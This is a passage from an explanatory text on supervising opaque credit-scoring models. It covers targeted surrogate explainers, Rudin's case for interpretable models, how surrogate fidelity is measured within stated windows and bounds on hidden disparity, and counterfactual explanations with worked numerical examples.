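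A surrogate that uses only the postcode accounts for 4% of the variation, so it is almost useless as a general description of the model. But it predicts 13% inside the listed postcodes and 8% outside them, and the supervisor was looking for that 5-point difference. If the supervisor requires the difference to be zero, the prediction for the 200 applicants falls to about 6% and the lender approves them.

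When a supervisor is concerned about a gap between groups, the best inputs for the surrogate are the ones that best predict an applicant's group, which are not necessarily the ones that best predict default. Neither the model nor the surrogate has to include group membership as an input, but someone must know or estimate it to choose the surrogate's inputs.

### The test on credit bureau files

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tried this on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on 80% of the files and tested it on the rest. The model used 518 inputs to predict whether a borrower would repay over the next 24 months. The inputs did not include race or ethnicity, and the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. They counted borrowers as approved if their predicted chance of repayment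 was at least 85%.

Each surrogate had five inputs, as did the simple models. There are about 300 billion ways to choose five inputs from 518, so the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to find a good set. The results on the test files were:

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
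| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's preferred version | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's preferred version | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Both gaps favour non-minority borrowers. The error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 0.130. According to the paper's introduction, a very simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point. Its results table shows a larger reduction, from 4.5 points *to* 1.0 in the regulator's version and to 1.8 in the lender's.

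The complex model with a targeted explainer therefore beat both simple models on accuracy and on the approval gap. The two explainers use quite different inputs. Three of the general explainer's five inputs concern past trouble with debt, such as the share of a person's accounts that were ever overdue, and do not appear in the targeted explainer. In their place, the targeted explainer uses signs of how people use credit and how much they can get, such as their average card limit.

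The result is less decisive than the approval gap suggests. Under the targeted explainer, average predicted repayment still differed by 4.0 points between the groups, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model, so the approval gap might return at a different cut-off. The constraint also reduced accuracy by a fair amount. For comparison, a commercial credit score with no other input gave an error of 0.1031.

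The choice of explainer mattered much less in a second test, where the regulator worried about losses in a downturn. The error in the downturn was 0.1778 with no constraint, 0.1564 with the general explainer and 0.1555 with the targeted one. The inputs that predict default are much the same in ordinary times and in a downturn, so the general explainer already included roughly the right ones.

### What the result assumes

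The theorems explicitly assume that the lender minimises squared error, that the surrogate is linear in a few inputs, and that the lender's set of possible models includes at least the linear ones. They also assume that the supervisor knows the population's statistics as well as the lender does, and that the supervisor's goal amounts to being close to some ideal prediction.

The setup also assumes that the coefficients the supervisor sees come from the model the lender uses, computed on the right applicants. A lender could avoid the constraint entirely by fitting the surrogate to a more acceptable model, and checking for this is a separate problem.

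The hardest requirement in practice may be knowing what to suspect. An explainer targeted at postcodes could miss a problem that lies in the type of phone people apply from. An examiner with no particular suspicion would do better to start with a general surrogate, or with the disparity itself, and target the next request at whatever looks odd. The examiner also needs authority to act on a disparity, which federal examiners enforcing ECOA have largely lacked since the CFPB's 2026 rule.

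Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, divide regulation into stages before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A surrogate cannot exist before the lender has trained a model, but a supervisor can check the surrogate before the lender uses the model to refuse anyone.

### Rudin's case for simple decision models

Rudin would rather have lenders stop using opaque models for important decisions than explain them better. She gives five reasons.

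Her first point is that opaque models are often no more accurate than simple ones. When the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared facts, she finds little difference between complex and simple methods. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data.

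The credit bureau test supports her more than its conclusion suggests. A linear model that used all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, compared with 0.0934 for the trees. The five-input models did badly mainly because they had only five inputs. A supervisor could also apply the targeted constraint to the 518-input model and still inspect every coefficient, because the model would remain linear.

People may not be able to understand a model with 518 coefficients. Rudin notes that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. When Blattner, Nelson and Spiess related default to just eight of their inputs, two near-duplicate inputs got coefficients of about +9.5 and −9.5, so their effects almost cancel out. Someone reading either coefficient alone would badly misjudge that input's importance. *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model,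 and Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field. Anyone drafting a ban on opaque models would have to decide whether a model with 518 coefficients counts as opaque.

Rudin's second reason is that explanations "must be wrong". A perfectly faithful surrogate would be the original model, and one that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. A surrogate may also use different inputs from the original. Her example is the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

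This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why the model refused a particular person. In the two-fact example above, the general surrogate was wrong about only 2% of applicants, but those were the 200 people whom the postcode had harmed. The problem is less serious for a supervisor measuring a disparity. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions", and the targeted explainer is useful as such a summary. Its coefficient on postcode accurately describes how the lender's scores vary with postcode, even though the surrogate reproduces almost nothing else. It would be a mistake to conclude from the coefficient that the model uses postcode as an input, and Rudin attributes this kind of mistake to ProPublica.

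The third reason is that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. Her example is an image classifier whose highlighted pixels look the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Constraining a surrogate doesn't solve this, because the lender still controls everything the surrogate omits.

Her last two reasons concern the people who use the model. A judge can't easily combine an opaque score with facts that the model lacks, such as the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS does not count. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. A loan officer faces both problems, and giving a supervisor a surrogate would not remove either.

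Recent papers still disagree about the value of post-hoc explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) agrees with Rudin that they approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to how it reaches them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them against critics who say that they match the model's reasoning only by luck. The result of Blattner, Nelson and Spiess supports a narrower defence that suits supervision better, which is that a surrogate can let a supervisor detect and limit one particular harm even if it describes the model's reasoning poorly.

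Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, and she thinks it might apply to credit scoring. The weaker would require firms that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Even a supervisor who rejects the ban has good reason to want the weaker rule, because the choice between banning complex models and constraining them depends on how much accuracy a simple model would lose. The invented lender could fit a few simple models to its repayment records and report their errors beside those of its complex model, without disclosing any weights.

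## How faithful a surrogate is within a stated window

In the two-fact example, the general surrogate matched the decision model on 98% of files but showed none of the 20-point disparity. The lender could truthfully report the 98%, but a supervisor who read it as a measure of overall quality would draw the wrong conclusion. To use such a figure, a supervisor has to know what the lender counted, on which files, for which model version and over which dates.

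### Measures of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the decision model's on a named set of inputs. For decisions, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use the obvious measure:

fidelity = files with matching decisions ÷ all files

The remainder is the disagreement rate, *d*. A surrogate with 98% fidelity has a *d* of 2%.

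Scores need a different measure, because two scores are rarely identical. The mean absolute difference is the average distance between the surrogate's score and the decision model's. Another common choice is R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a crude rule that gives everyone the average score:

R² = 1 − average of [ *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*) ]² ÷ average of [ *f*(*x*) − *m* ]²

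Here *f* is the decision model, *g* is the surrogate and *m* is the average of *f* over the chosen files. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting *m* for every file. The same errors give a higher R² when applicants' scores vary widely than when they are similar, so R² values from different sets of files are hard to compare.

For the general surrogate in the two-fact example, the figures are:

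| Measure | All 10,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching decisions | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.24 points | 1.31 points | 0.13 points |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.999 |

The figures for all applicants are close to those for group B because nine applicants in ten belong to it.

A high-fidelity surrogate can still predict default poorly. In tests on regression problems, *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear surrogates that closely tracked a neural network but predicted real outcomes worse than the network did. Some also did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A lender therefore can't use its surrogate's errors to show how much accuracy it would lose by switching to a simple decision model.

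High fidelity also does not settle which inputs matter most, so two equally faithful surrogates can give an examiner different accounts of the same refusal. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates for 250 people in US census data and varied how he drew the sample files around each person. The surrogates' average squared error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 across five ways of drawing the files from real records. But drawing a second sample in the same way changed the top-ranked input for 8% of people, and shuffling all the columns changed it for 20%.

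### The three parts of a window

A window is the set of inputs, the model version and the dates that a claimed fidelity figure covers. Changing any of them can change the figure.

A surrogate's fidelity depends partly on the inputs used to test it. Suppose the invented lender advertises in the listed postcodes, and its next 10,000 applicants include 1,000 people from there with no missed payment, up from 200. The general surrogate is wrong about all of them, so its fidelity falls from 98% to 90%, although neither the surrogate nor the decision model has changed. A lender could also report 100% fidelity by leaving the listed postcodes out of the test.

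Some surrogates match the decision model on every possible input and need no such limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm that turns a model made of many trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. The search is NP-hard, so computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the model, and the smallest exact tree may still be too big for anyone to read. A firm can instead check agreement only on a finite list of files. The survey also describes a compromise between the two, in which the surrogate must match the model on all plausible inputs but may differ on implausible ones.

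Many tools measure fidelity on artificial files, which may be implausible. When Burger added random noise to five numerical fields in the census data, 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. LIME's generator, on a different set of fields, produced impossible values in 0.2% of records, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% of its records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones. Artificial files are useful for testing the model on hypothetical cases, but if the supervisor wants to know how it treated last quarter's applicants, the lender should measure fidelity on those applicants' files.

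The model version has to include the threshold. If the lender raised its threshold from 10% to 12%, it would approve the 200 applicants with a score of 11%, and the general surrogate's decision fidelity would rise from 98% to 100%. Its mean absolute difference and R² would stay the same. Retraining can also change the scores, in which case the old figures describe a model the lender no longer uses.

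Dates matter because a long window averages over different conditions. If fidelity is 98% in one quarter and 90% in the next, and both have the same number of applications, the lender can report 94% for the half-year, which is wrong for both quarters.

### From fidelity to disparity

A supervisor who studies a surrogate in order to learn about a disparity needs to know how far the surrogate's approval gap can be from the decision model's. Let *d*_A be the share of group A on which the surrogate and the model disagree, and *d*_B the same share for group B. Each disagreement changes the number of approvals in its group by one. The surrogate's approval rate for group A is therefore within *d*_A of the model's, and its rate for group B is within *d*_B. Since the gap is the difference between the two rates,

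| model's gap − surrogate's gap | ≤ *d*_A + *d*_B

A surrogate can match 95% of a model's decisions and show no gap in approval rates between two groups even when the model's own gap is 50 points. Suppose a supervisor knows only that a surrogate matches 95% of the invented lender's 10,000 decisions and approves 80% of each group. All 500 disagreements could be among the 1,000 applicants in group A. If the model refuses these 500 people and the surrogate approves them, the model approves 30% of group A and 80% of group B.

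The problem is worse for small groups. Group A makes up a tenth of the applicants, so each percentage point of overall disagreement can hide a gap of up to 10 points. The lender would need 99.8% overall fidelity to limit the hidden gap to 2 points. The two-fact example is a worst case, with an overall *d* of 2% and a hidden gap of 20 points.

Reporting fidelity by group narrows the possible error in the surrogate's gap. If the surrogate matches 95% of decisions in each group, its gap can be wrong by at most 10 points instead of 50. The supervisor can learn more by asking which way the errors go. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that the difference between the surrogate's gap and the model's equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals within a group therefore cancel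 out. If the surrogate wrongly approves 25 people in group A and wrongly refuses another 25, *d*_A is 5% but the approval rate is exactly right.

A supervisor who has every decision and every applicant's group can compute the gap without a surrogate. The bound matters when the supervisor relies on the surrogate to explain the gap or to predict it among people who have not applied yet.

### Measured differences between groups

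Balagopalan and colleagues also checked whether fidelity differs between groups. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and explained the models with two local and two global methods. The largest differences came from the neural network that predicted whether law students in five racial groups would pass the bar. LIME's fidelity for the worst-off group was 21 percentage points below its average, and a global surrogate's was 13.5 points below. In the intensive care data, no group fell more than about 1 point below average.

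Surrogates with fewer inputs often had larger differences in fidelity between groups, but supervisors want surrogates short enough to read. Rebalancing the groups before fitting helped only in some cases. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so a lender can't check one minority group and assume the rest are fine. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that explanations for some groups can be less stable and more complicated.

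When a supervisor with query access builds its own surrogate, the surrogate's scores start to agree with the model's before its disparity does. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate of a toxic-comment classifier that they had deliberately biased. The surrogate's scores agreed well with the classifier's after a few hundred queries. Its disparity, defined as the difference in how well the scores ranked comments about two groups, settled near the true value only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, the surrogate often showed the correct direction of the disparity but badly misestimated its size.

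Their solution is to search for two surrogates that both fit all the answers so far, one with the largest possible disparity and one with the smallest, and then query the comments on which the two differ most. As the answers come in, the range between the two disparities narrows. Estimating the disparity to within 0.02 took an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. Reporting the range is also more honest than reporting one surrogate's disparity, because it shows how much the queries have left open.

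### Fidelity near the threshold

A surrogate with small score errors can still get many decisions wrong. Suppose a surrogate's score is never more than 1 point from that of the invented lender's model. The two can disagree about a decision only if the model's score is within 1 point of the 10% threshold. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 450 of the 9,000 in group B are that close, then *d*_A could be as high as 30% and *d*_B as high as 5%. The surrogate's approval gap could then be wrong by up to 35 points.

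Conversely, large errors far from the threshold don't reduce decision fidelity. If the model gives someone a 60% chance of default and the surrogate gives 30%, both scores lead to refusal. A supervisor who cares about approvals should therefore ask for a separate fidelity figure for applicants near the threshold. In the two-fact example, the general surrogate is wrong about all 200 applicants who score between 8% and 12%, so its fidelity there is zero.

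### How many files to check

When the supervisor can't compare every file, it can estimate the disagreement rate from a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. To estimate the rate to within *t* with confidence 1 − δ, the supervisor needs

*n* = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2*t*²)

For an error of at most 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, *t* is 0.03 and δ is 0.05, so *n* = 3.689 ÷ 0.0018, or about 2,050 files. Halving the error to 1.5 points requires four times as many files. The number of files needed does not depend on how many inputs or weights the model has.

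The supervisor needs 2,050 files from each group, because a sample of 2,050 from all applicants would include only about 205 from group A. To be 95% confident that both estimates are right, it needs about 2,435 from each. The two groups' errors add up, so if the measured disagreement is 2% in each group, the surrogate's gap could be wrong by as much as 10 points, 4 from the disagreement and 6 from sampling error.

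The invented lender had only 1,000 applicants from group A in the quarter, so the supervisor can't draw a sample of 2,050. It can compare all 1,000, with no sampling error for that quarter. If it treats them as a sample of the people who might apply under similar conditions, the error is about 4.3 points. It could also pool several quarters, but that widens the window and mixes conditions.

The formula gives a wider margin of error than necessary when disagreements are rare. A supervisor who checks 2,050 files and finds no disagreement can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 0.15%. But a random sample contains few files near the threshold. If 5% of group B's applicants score within 1 point of it, a sample of 2,050 has about 100 of them, and the supervisor can estimate fidelity there only to within 14 percentage points. The supervisor should sample that band separately.

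The formula also assumes that the lender fixed the surrogate before anyone drew the sample. A lender that tries thousands of surrogates on the same files and keeps the best one will overstate its fidelity. The files must also be drawn at random. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study surrogates that chemists and engineers use to pick promising designs, and prove that one with an almost perfect R² can still make the worst possible choice. Picking the top-rated candidate tends to pick out the surrogate's mistakes. If a surrogate badly overrates a share *p* of candidates, the chance that the top one out of *N* is a mistake can be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a surrogate overrated only 2% of all files, and an examiner opened the highest-rated file in each batch of 50, up to 64% of the opened files could be mistakes.

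### Fidelity for a single applicant

Local surrogates explain one person's case, so their fidelity matters most close to that case. Burger measured this local fidelity on an artificial problem in which a neural network separated two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a simple surrogate around each from 3,000 random points nearby, and tested it on another 4,500. For each region he calculated Target-Model Skill, which works like R² except that the evaluator chooses and names the baseline. His baseline gave every point the network's average probability in the sample around the case.

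| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Average squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The error close to the case was twice the average for the neighbourhood. The average was lower because over three-quarters of the points were far from the case, where the surrogate fitted well. At the explained cases, the surrogate's probability was off by 19 percentage points on average. Burger chose cases on a curved boundary, which a straight-line surrogate fits poorly, so the effect may be smaller for a typical loan file. But refused applicants who just missed the threshold are in much the same position as his cases, and they are the most likely to dispute the decision.

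One remedy is to force the surrogate to be exact at the case it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, do this for linear rules with at most *k* inputs, after converting every input to a yes-or-no fact. They then ask how far to trust the rule for other people. Their "relevance error", for a yes-or-no decision, is the chance that the model decides differently for someone to whom the rule gives the same value as the applicant. Computing the best rule by that standard is intractable for neural networks, but they prove that

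relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* × fidelity error

where the fidelity error is the rule's average squared error on altered files, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and σ sets how closely those files resemble the applicant's. At σ = 0, each fact in an altered file is a coin toss. At σ = 2, each fact has a 12% chance of differing from the applicant's, and at σ = 4 the chance is 1.8%. For a rule with five inputs and a fidelity error of 2%, the formula gives:

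| σ | Multiplier | Relevance error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.89 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 1.09 | 2.2% |

Good average fidelity over a narrow window guarantees quite a lot about people who resemble the applicant in the relevant respects, but almost nothing about them if the window is wide. However, a narrow window covers few people. In tests, LIME often failed to reproduce the model's output even for the case it was explaining.

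A firm can also choose the fidelity it wants and then look for the window where it holds. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use only queries to search for the largest box around a case in which fidelity stays above a chosen level everywhere. The search enlarges the box when it finds no violation and shrinks it when it finds one. It can miss a small pocket of low fidelity. If the worst pocket fills 0.1% of the box, 1,000 random queries have up to a 37% chance of missing it, and 5,000 have up to a 0.7% chance. Their best method concentrates its queries where fidelity already looks low. Such a box would show an applicant how far her income or debts could change before the explanation stopped applying.

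### Surrogates that a language model built from queries

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) shows how high fidelity can be on realistic models without access to their weights. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death, or death or dependency, after six months. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all. Each flawed copy had one planted fault: it underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added an arbitrary jump at some age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every model three times and could only submit patients' details and see the resulting predictions.

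The researchers measured fidelity on patients who had joined the trial after those in the training data. They worked in log-odds, the scale of *z* in the toy credit model. The results were:

| | Language model's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Average R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |

Even with an R² of 0.976, an error of 0.126 in log-odds can change a decision. At the invented lender's threshold, that error would turn a 10% chance of default into 8.9% or 11.2%. The surrogates were least faithful to the neural networks, where the average error of 0.269 would turn 10% into 7.8% or 12.7%. Having the weights made little difference for the two networks on which Liu and Yang tried it. The R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 from queries alone.

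The surrogates were also too long to take in at a glance, and Liu and Yang expect that shorter versions would be less faithful.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. This detection rate is more useful for supervision than the R², because a flaw that affects a small subgroup may hardly change the average. The planted subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients, and the flaw would turn a 10% risk for one of them into 3.9%.

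The language model may not do as well everywhere, because the flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws without a language model. The language model also reported many minor problems. Of 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because they described real but small steps in the model, and 15% described something that the researchers could not find in the model. A supervisor could use a language model to propose problems, as Liu and Yang suggest, and have a program check each one against the model before an examiner reads it.

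### Drift, retraining and expiry

Drift is a change in the applicants over time. If the model and the surrogate stay the same and the lender has reported fidelity separately for each kind of applicant, a supervisor can often predict how drift will affect fidelity. In the advertising example, the supervisor could have calculated the fall to 90% from the new mix of applicants. A supervisor can't do this for a kind of applicant that was absent from the original window.

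Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this limit as a theorem. They construct two models that differ only in the weight on one input, and that input is zero for everyone in the test data. The models agree on every test case, so no statistic computed from those predictions can distinguish them, but their predictions differ once the input takes another value. Suppose the invented lender's application form has a field for overdrafts that every applicant leaves blank this quarter. A surrogate could match the model perfectly now and fail next quarter, when people begin to fill in the field. The theorem shows that such a pair of models can exist, not that real models often have such a hidden difference. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding it requires access to the model's structure. A supervisor with query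 access could instead fill in the blank field itself, although it may not find the right combination among hundreds of fields.

Retraining is a clearer case because it replaces the model that the surrogate imitates. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a detector of unusual transactions on early card payments and retrained it on each of four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the inputs had shifted by then, but he detected no change in how the inputs related to fraud. He tested each explanation by replacing the five inputs it ranked highest with typical values and measuring how far the detector's score moved. Replacing the inputs chosen by the old explanations still moved the new detectors' scores substantially, but consistently less than replacing those chosen by fresh explanations. The shortfall was about the same in each period. His explanations were lists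 of important inputs rather than surrogates, and he used a single dataset, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to credit. Still, the result suggests that an outdated explanation can look reasonable for a long time, so it is risky to wait for obvious errors before replacing it.

Ma and Zhao propose treating trust in a surrogate as a licence. A surrogate gains the licence through an audit, loses it after retraining or drift, and can regain it only through a new audit against real results. They tested this by judging surrogates against a different objective from the one audited. All 24 renewed licences held, and each renewal took 120 new evaluations. In their field an evaluation may mean a laboratory experiment, so renewals can be expensive. A lender can run its own model on thousands of files at little cost, so it has no good reason to rely on an old figure.

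The invented lender's fidelity claim should lapse as soon as the lender retrains the model or moves the threshold. It should also lapse at the end of the next quarter unless the lender measures fidelity again on new files. An earlier check makes sense if the mix of applicants shifts sharply or a previously blank field starts to fill up. The supervisor and the lender should agree on those triggers in advance, because a lender that sees fidelity fall has a reason to argue that the change was too small to count.

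### What a usable fidelity statement contains

For the general surrogate in the two-fact example, a usable statement would look like this:

| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Surrogate | The full rule: 6.1% with no missed payment, 16.1% otherwise |
| Model version | The version number and the 10% threshold, with a published fingerprint of the model so that the lender can't swap it later |
| Inputs | All 10,000 real applications, none of which the lender used to fit the surrogate |
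| Dates | 1 July to 30 September |
| Matching decisions | 80% in group A, 100% in group B |
| Mean absolute difference in scores | 1.31 points in group A, 0.13 points in group B |
| Direction of errors | 200 wrong approvals in group A, no wrong refusals |
| Near the threshold | No matches among the 200 applicants with scores from 8% to 12% |
| Sampling error | None for this quarter, because the test covers every application |
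| Expiry | 31 December, or earlier if the lender retrains the model or changes the threshold |

An examiner who saw this table would ask the lender why its model refused 200 people in group A whom the surrogate would approve. She would have little reason to look further if she had only the 98% figure.

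## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

The lender could answer the examiner's question about the 200 refused applicants by stating what different facts would have led the model to approve them. In the two-fact example, the answer is a different postcode. This kind of statement is called a counterfactual, and the lender can produce one for almost any refusal without disclosing the model's weights.

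*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactuals to everyone who receives an automated decision. It defines a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the input values behind a score and other values that would have led to a different score, with all remaining inputs unchanged. Ideally, the explanation changes the inputs as little as possible. The aim is to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The EU's Court of Justice mentioned this kind of explanation in a 2025 ruling on credit scores.

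### Searching for the smallest change

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. To find a counterfactual, the lender holds the weights fixed and adjusts one applicant's file. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered file *x*′ that minimises

λ × [ *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ ]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x* is the real file, *f*(*x*′) is the altered file's score, *y*′ is the target score (10% for the invented lender) and *d* is the distance between the two files. The number λ sets how much it costs to miss the target. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target. It can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so they run it from several random starting points, which also produces several different counterfactuals.

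For the distance, they suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| ÷ MAD*ₖ*

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between an applicant's value for input *k* and the median. Dividing each difference by it puts debts and missed payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

Take the refused applicant from the reason-code example, who had an 11% chance of default. Suppose the lender considers only whole percentage points of debt and whole payments. Two changes that would work are:

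| Change to her file | Predicted chance of default | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debts at 40% of income instead of 45% | 9.8% | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 9% | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 |

The table assumes that the MAD for debts is 10 points. Most applicants have no missed payments, so the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula would divide by zero. For that input, the lender uses the standard deviation instead, as Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) do in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. The standard deviation here is 0.8.

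The change in debts is the smaller of the two only because of the scaling. Without it, the distances would be 5 for debts and 1 for the missed payment, making the missed payment the smaller change. Barocas and colleagues count this scaling among the hidden assumptions of counterfactuals, since the spread of the training data may have little to do with how hard a change is to make. For example, cutting debts by five percentage points of income might take one applicant a month and another three years.

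### What makes a counterfactual useful

A counterfactual has to be valid, meaning the model would approve the altered file. The lender can check this by running the file through the model. Some methods search on a stand-in for the model, so their counterfactuals may fail this check. One method that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested searches on a LIME surrogate, and 7% of its counterfactuals for a set of credit files didn't change the model's decision.

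A counterfactual should also change few inputs and describe a file that could exist. Wachter and colleagues' first counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' grades gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although only 0 and 1 were meaningful values. When they allowed only 0 and 1, one student with a previous grade average of 2.7 got a counterfactual average of 8.4. They fixed this by rescaling the measure of distance between the original and counterfactual inputs.

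Finally, the change should be one that the person can make, but sometimes no such change exists. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that everyone can gain approval from a linear model if it uses at least one input that people can raise or lower without limit. If the changeable inputs all have limits, a fixed input can make approval impossible. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of three good habits, subtracts 1.5 points for an old bankruptcy, and has a pass mark of 3. Someone with the bankruptcy can score at most 1.5, even with all three habits.

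This last constraint helps applicants but can mislead a supervisor. The invented lender might reasonably exclude postcode from the search because it can't expect people to move house. In the two-fact model, the search would then find nothing for the 200 applicants. In a model with more inputs, it might produce advice to reduce their debts, which would be valid but would leave out the postcode. A supervisor should therefore ask for a list of the inputs the lender held fixed, and for a second set of counterfactuals with nothing held fixed.

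The lender's choice of which valid counterfactual to report matters even when it holds nothing fixed. The applicant with the 11% score can act on the advice about her debts, but she can't undo a payment she really missed. If her bank recorded the second missed payment by mistake, though, the counterfactual about missed payments would prompt her to check her file and get it corrected. If the lender reports only the smallest change, she may spend a year paying down debt to make up for the bank's error. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals for this reason. A supervisor can also ask for every counterfactual the search found and the rule the lender used to pick one.

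### File edits, real changes and the protected-trait test

A counterfactual search finds a file similar to the applicant's that the model would have approved. The result does not predict what will happen in the applicant's life or test for discrimination, though people can easily mistake it for either.

The search changes one input and holds the others fixed, but a real change usually affects several. If the applicant got her debts down to 40% of income by moving to a better-paid job, she would lose the benefit of twelve years in the old one. Even with three years in the new job, the model would put her at roughly 16%, further from approval than before. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that actions taken straight from the nearest counterfactual can be impossible or harder than necessary, because inputs affect one another. It proposes searching over actions instead and working out how each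 one affects the other inputs, which requires a causal model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models because they are hard to build and aren't needed to check a file for errors.

The protected-trait flip test works in the opposite direction from a counterfactual search, changing only the protected trait and checking whether the decision changes. A counterfactual that changes a protected trait is evidence that the trait affected the decision, but an ordinary counterfactual is a poor substitute for the flip test because it can leave the trait unchanged even when the trait did affect the decision. In the law-student example, two of the five students were black, and for both of them the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score. The three white students' counterfactuals changed only the exam score, so anyone who saw just those three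 would have found no sign that the model used race.

The flip test can also miss disparities caused by fields other than the one being switched. The two-fact model uses only missed payments and postcode, so switching the group field on all 10,000 files changes no decisions. The lender passes, even though the postcode produces its entire 20-point disparity. Switching each applicant between a listed and an unlisted postcode would change 8,000 decisions, but the supervisor would have to suspect the postcode first.

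Blattner and colleagues also trained real models without data on race or ethnicity, and all of them showed relatively large disparities. These gaps were not adjusted for differences in credit history, so they don't prove that any input was acting as a stand-in for race. But they show that a lender can pass the flip test and still have a disparity that needs explaining.

### Finding out whether an input matters

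A supervisor who suspects that an input affects decisions can test it by submitting pairs of files that differ only in that input. If 1% of all possible pairs would get different decisions, the supervisor needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked whether explanations could reduce that number, and found that a single counterfactual is enough for one kind of model.

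The model has to be linear, which means that it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The counterfactual has to be the nearest one in ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest way to reach a flat boundary is to go straight at it, and for a linear model that direction is given by the weights:

*x*′ − *x* = (a single number) × (*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*_d)

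An input moves if its weight is anything other than zero, and stays put if its weight is zero.

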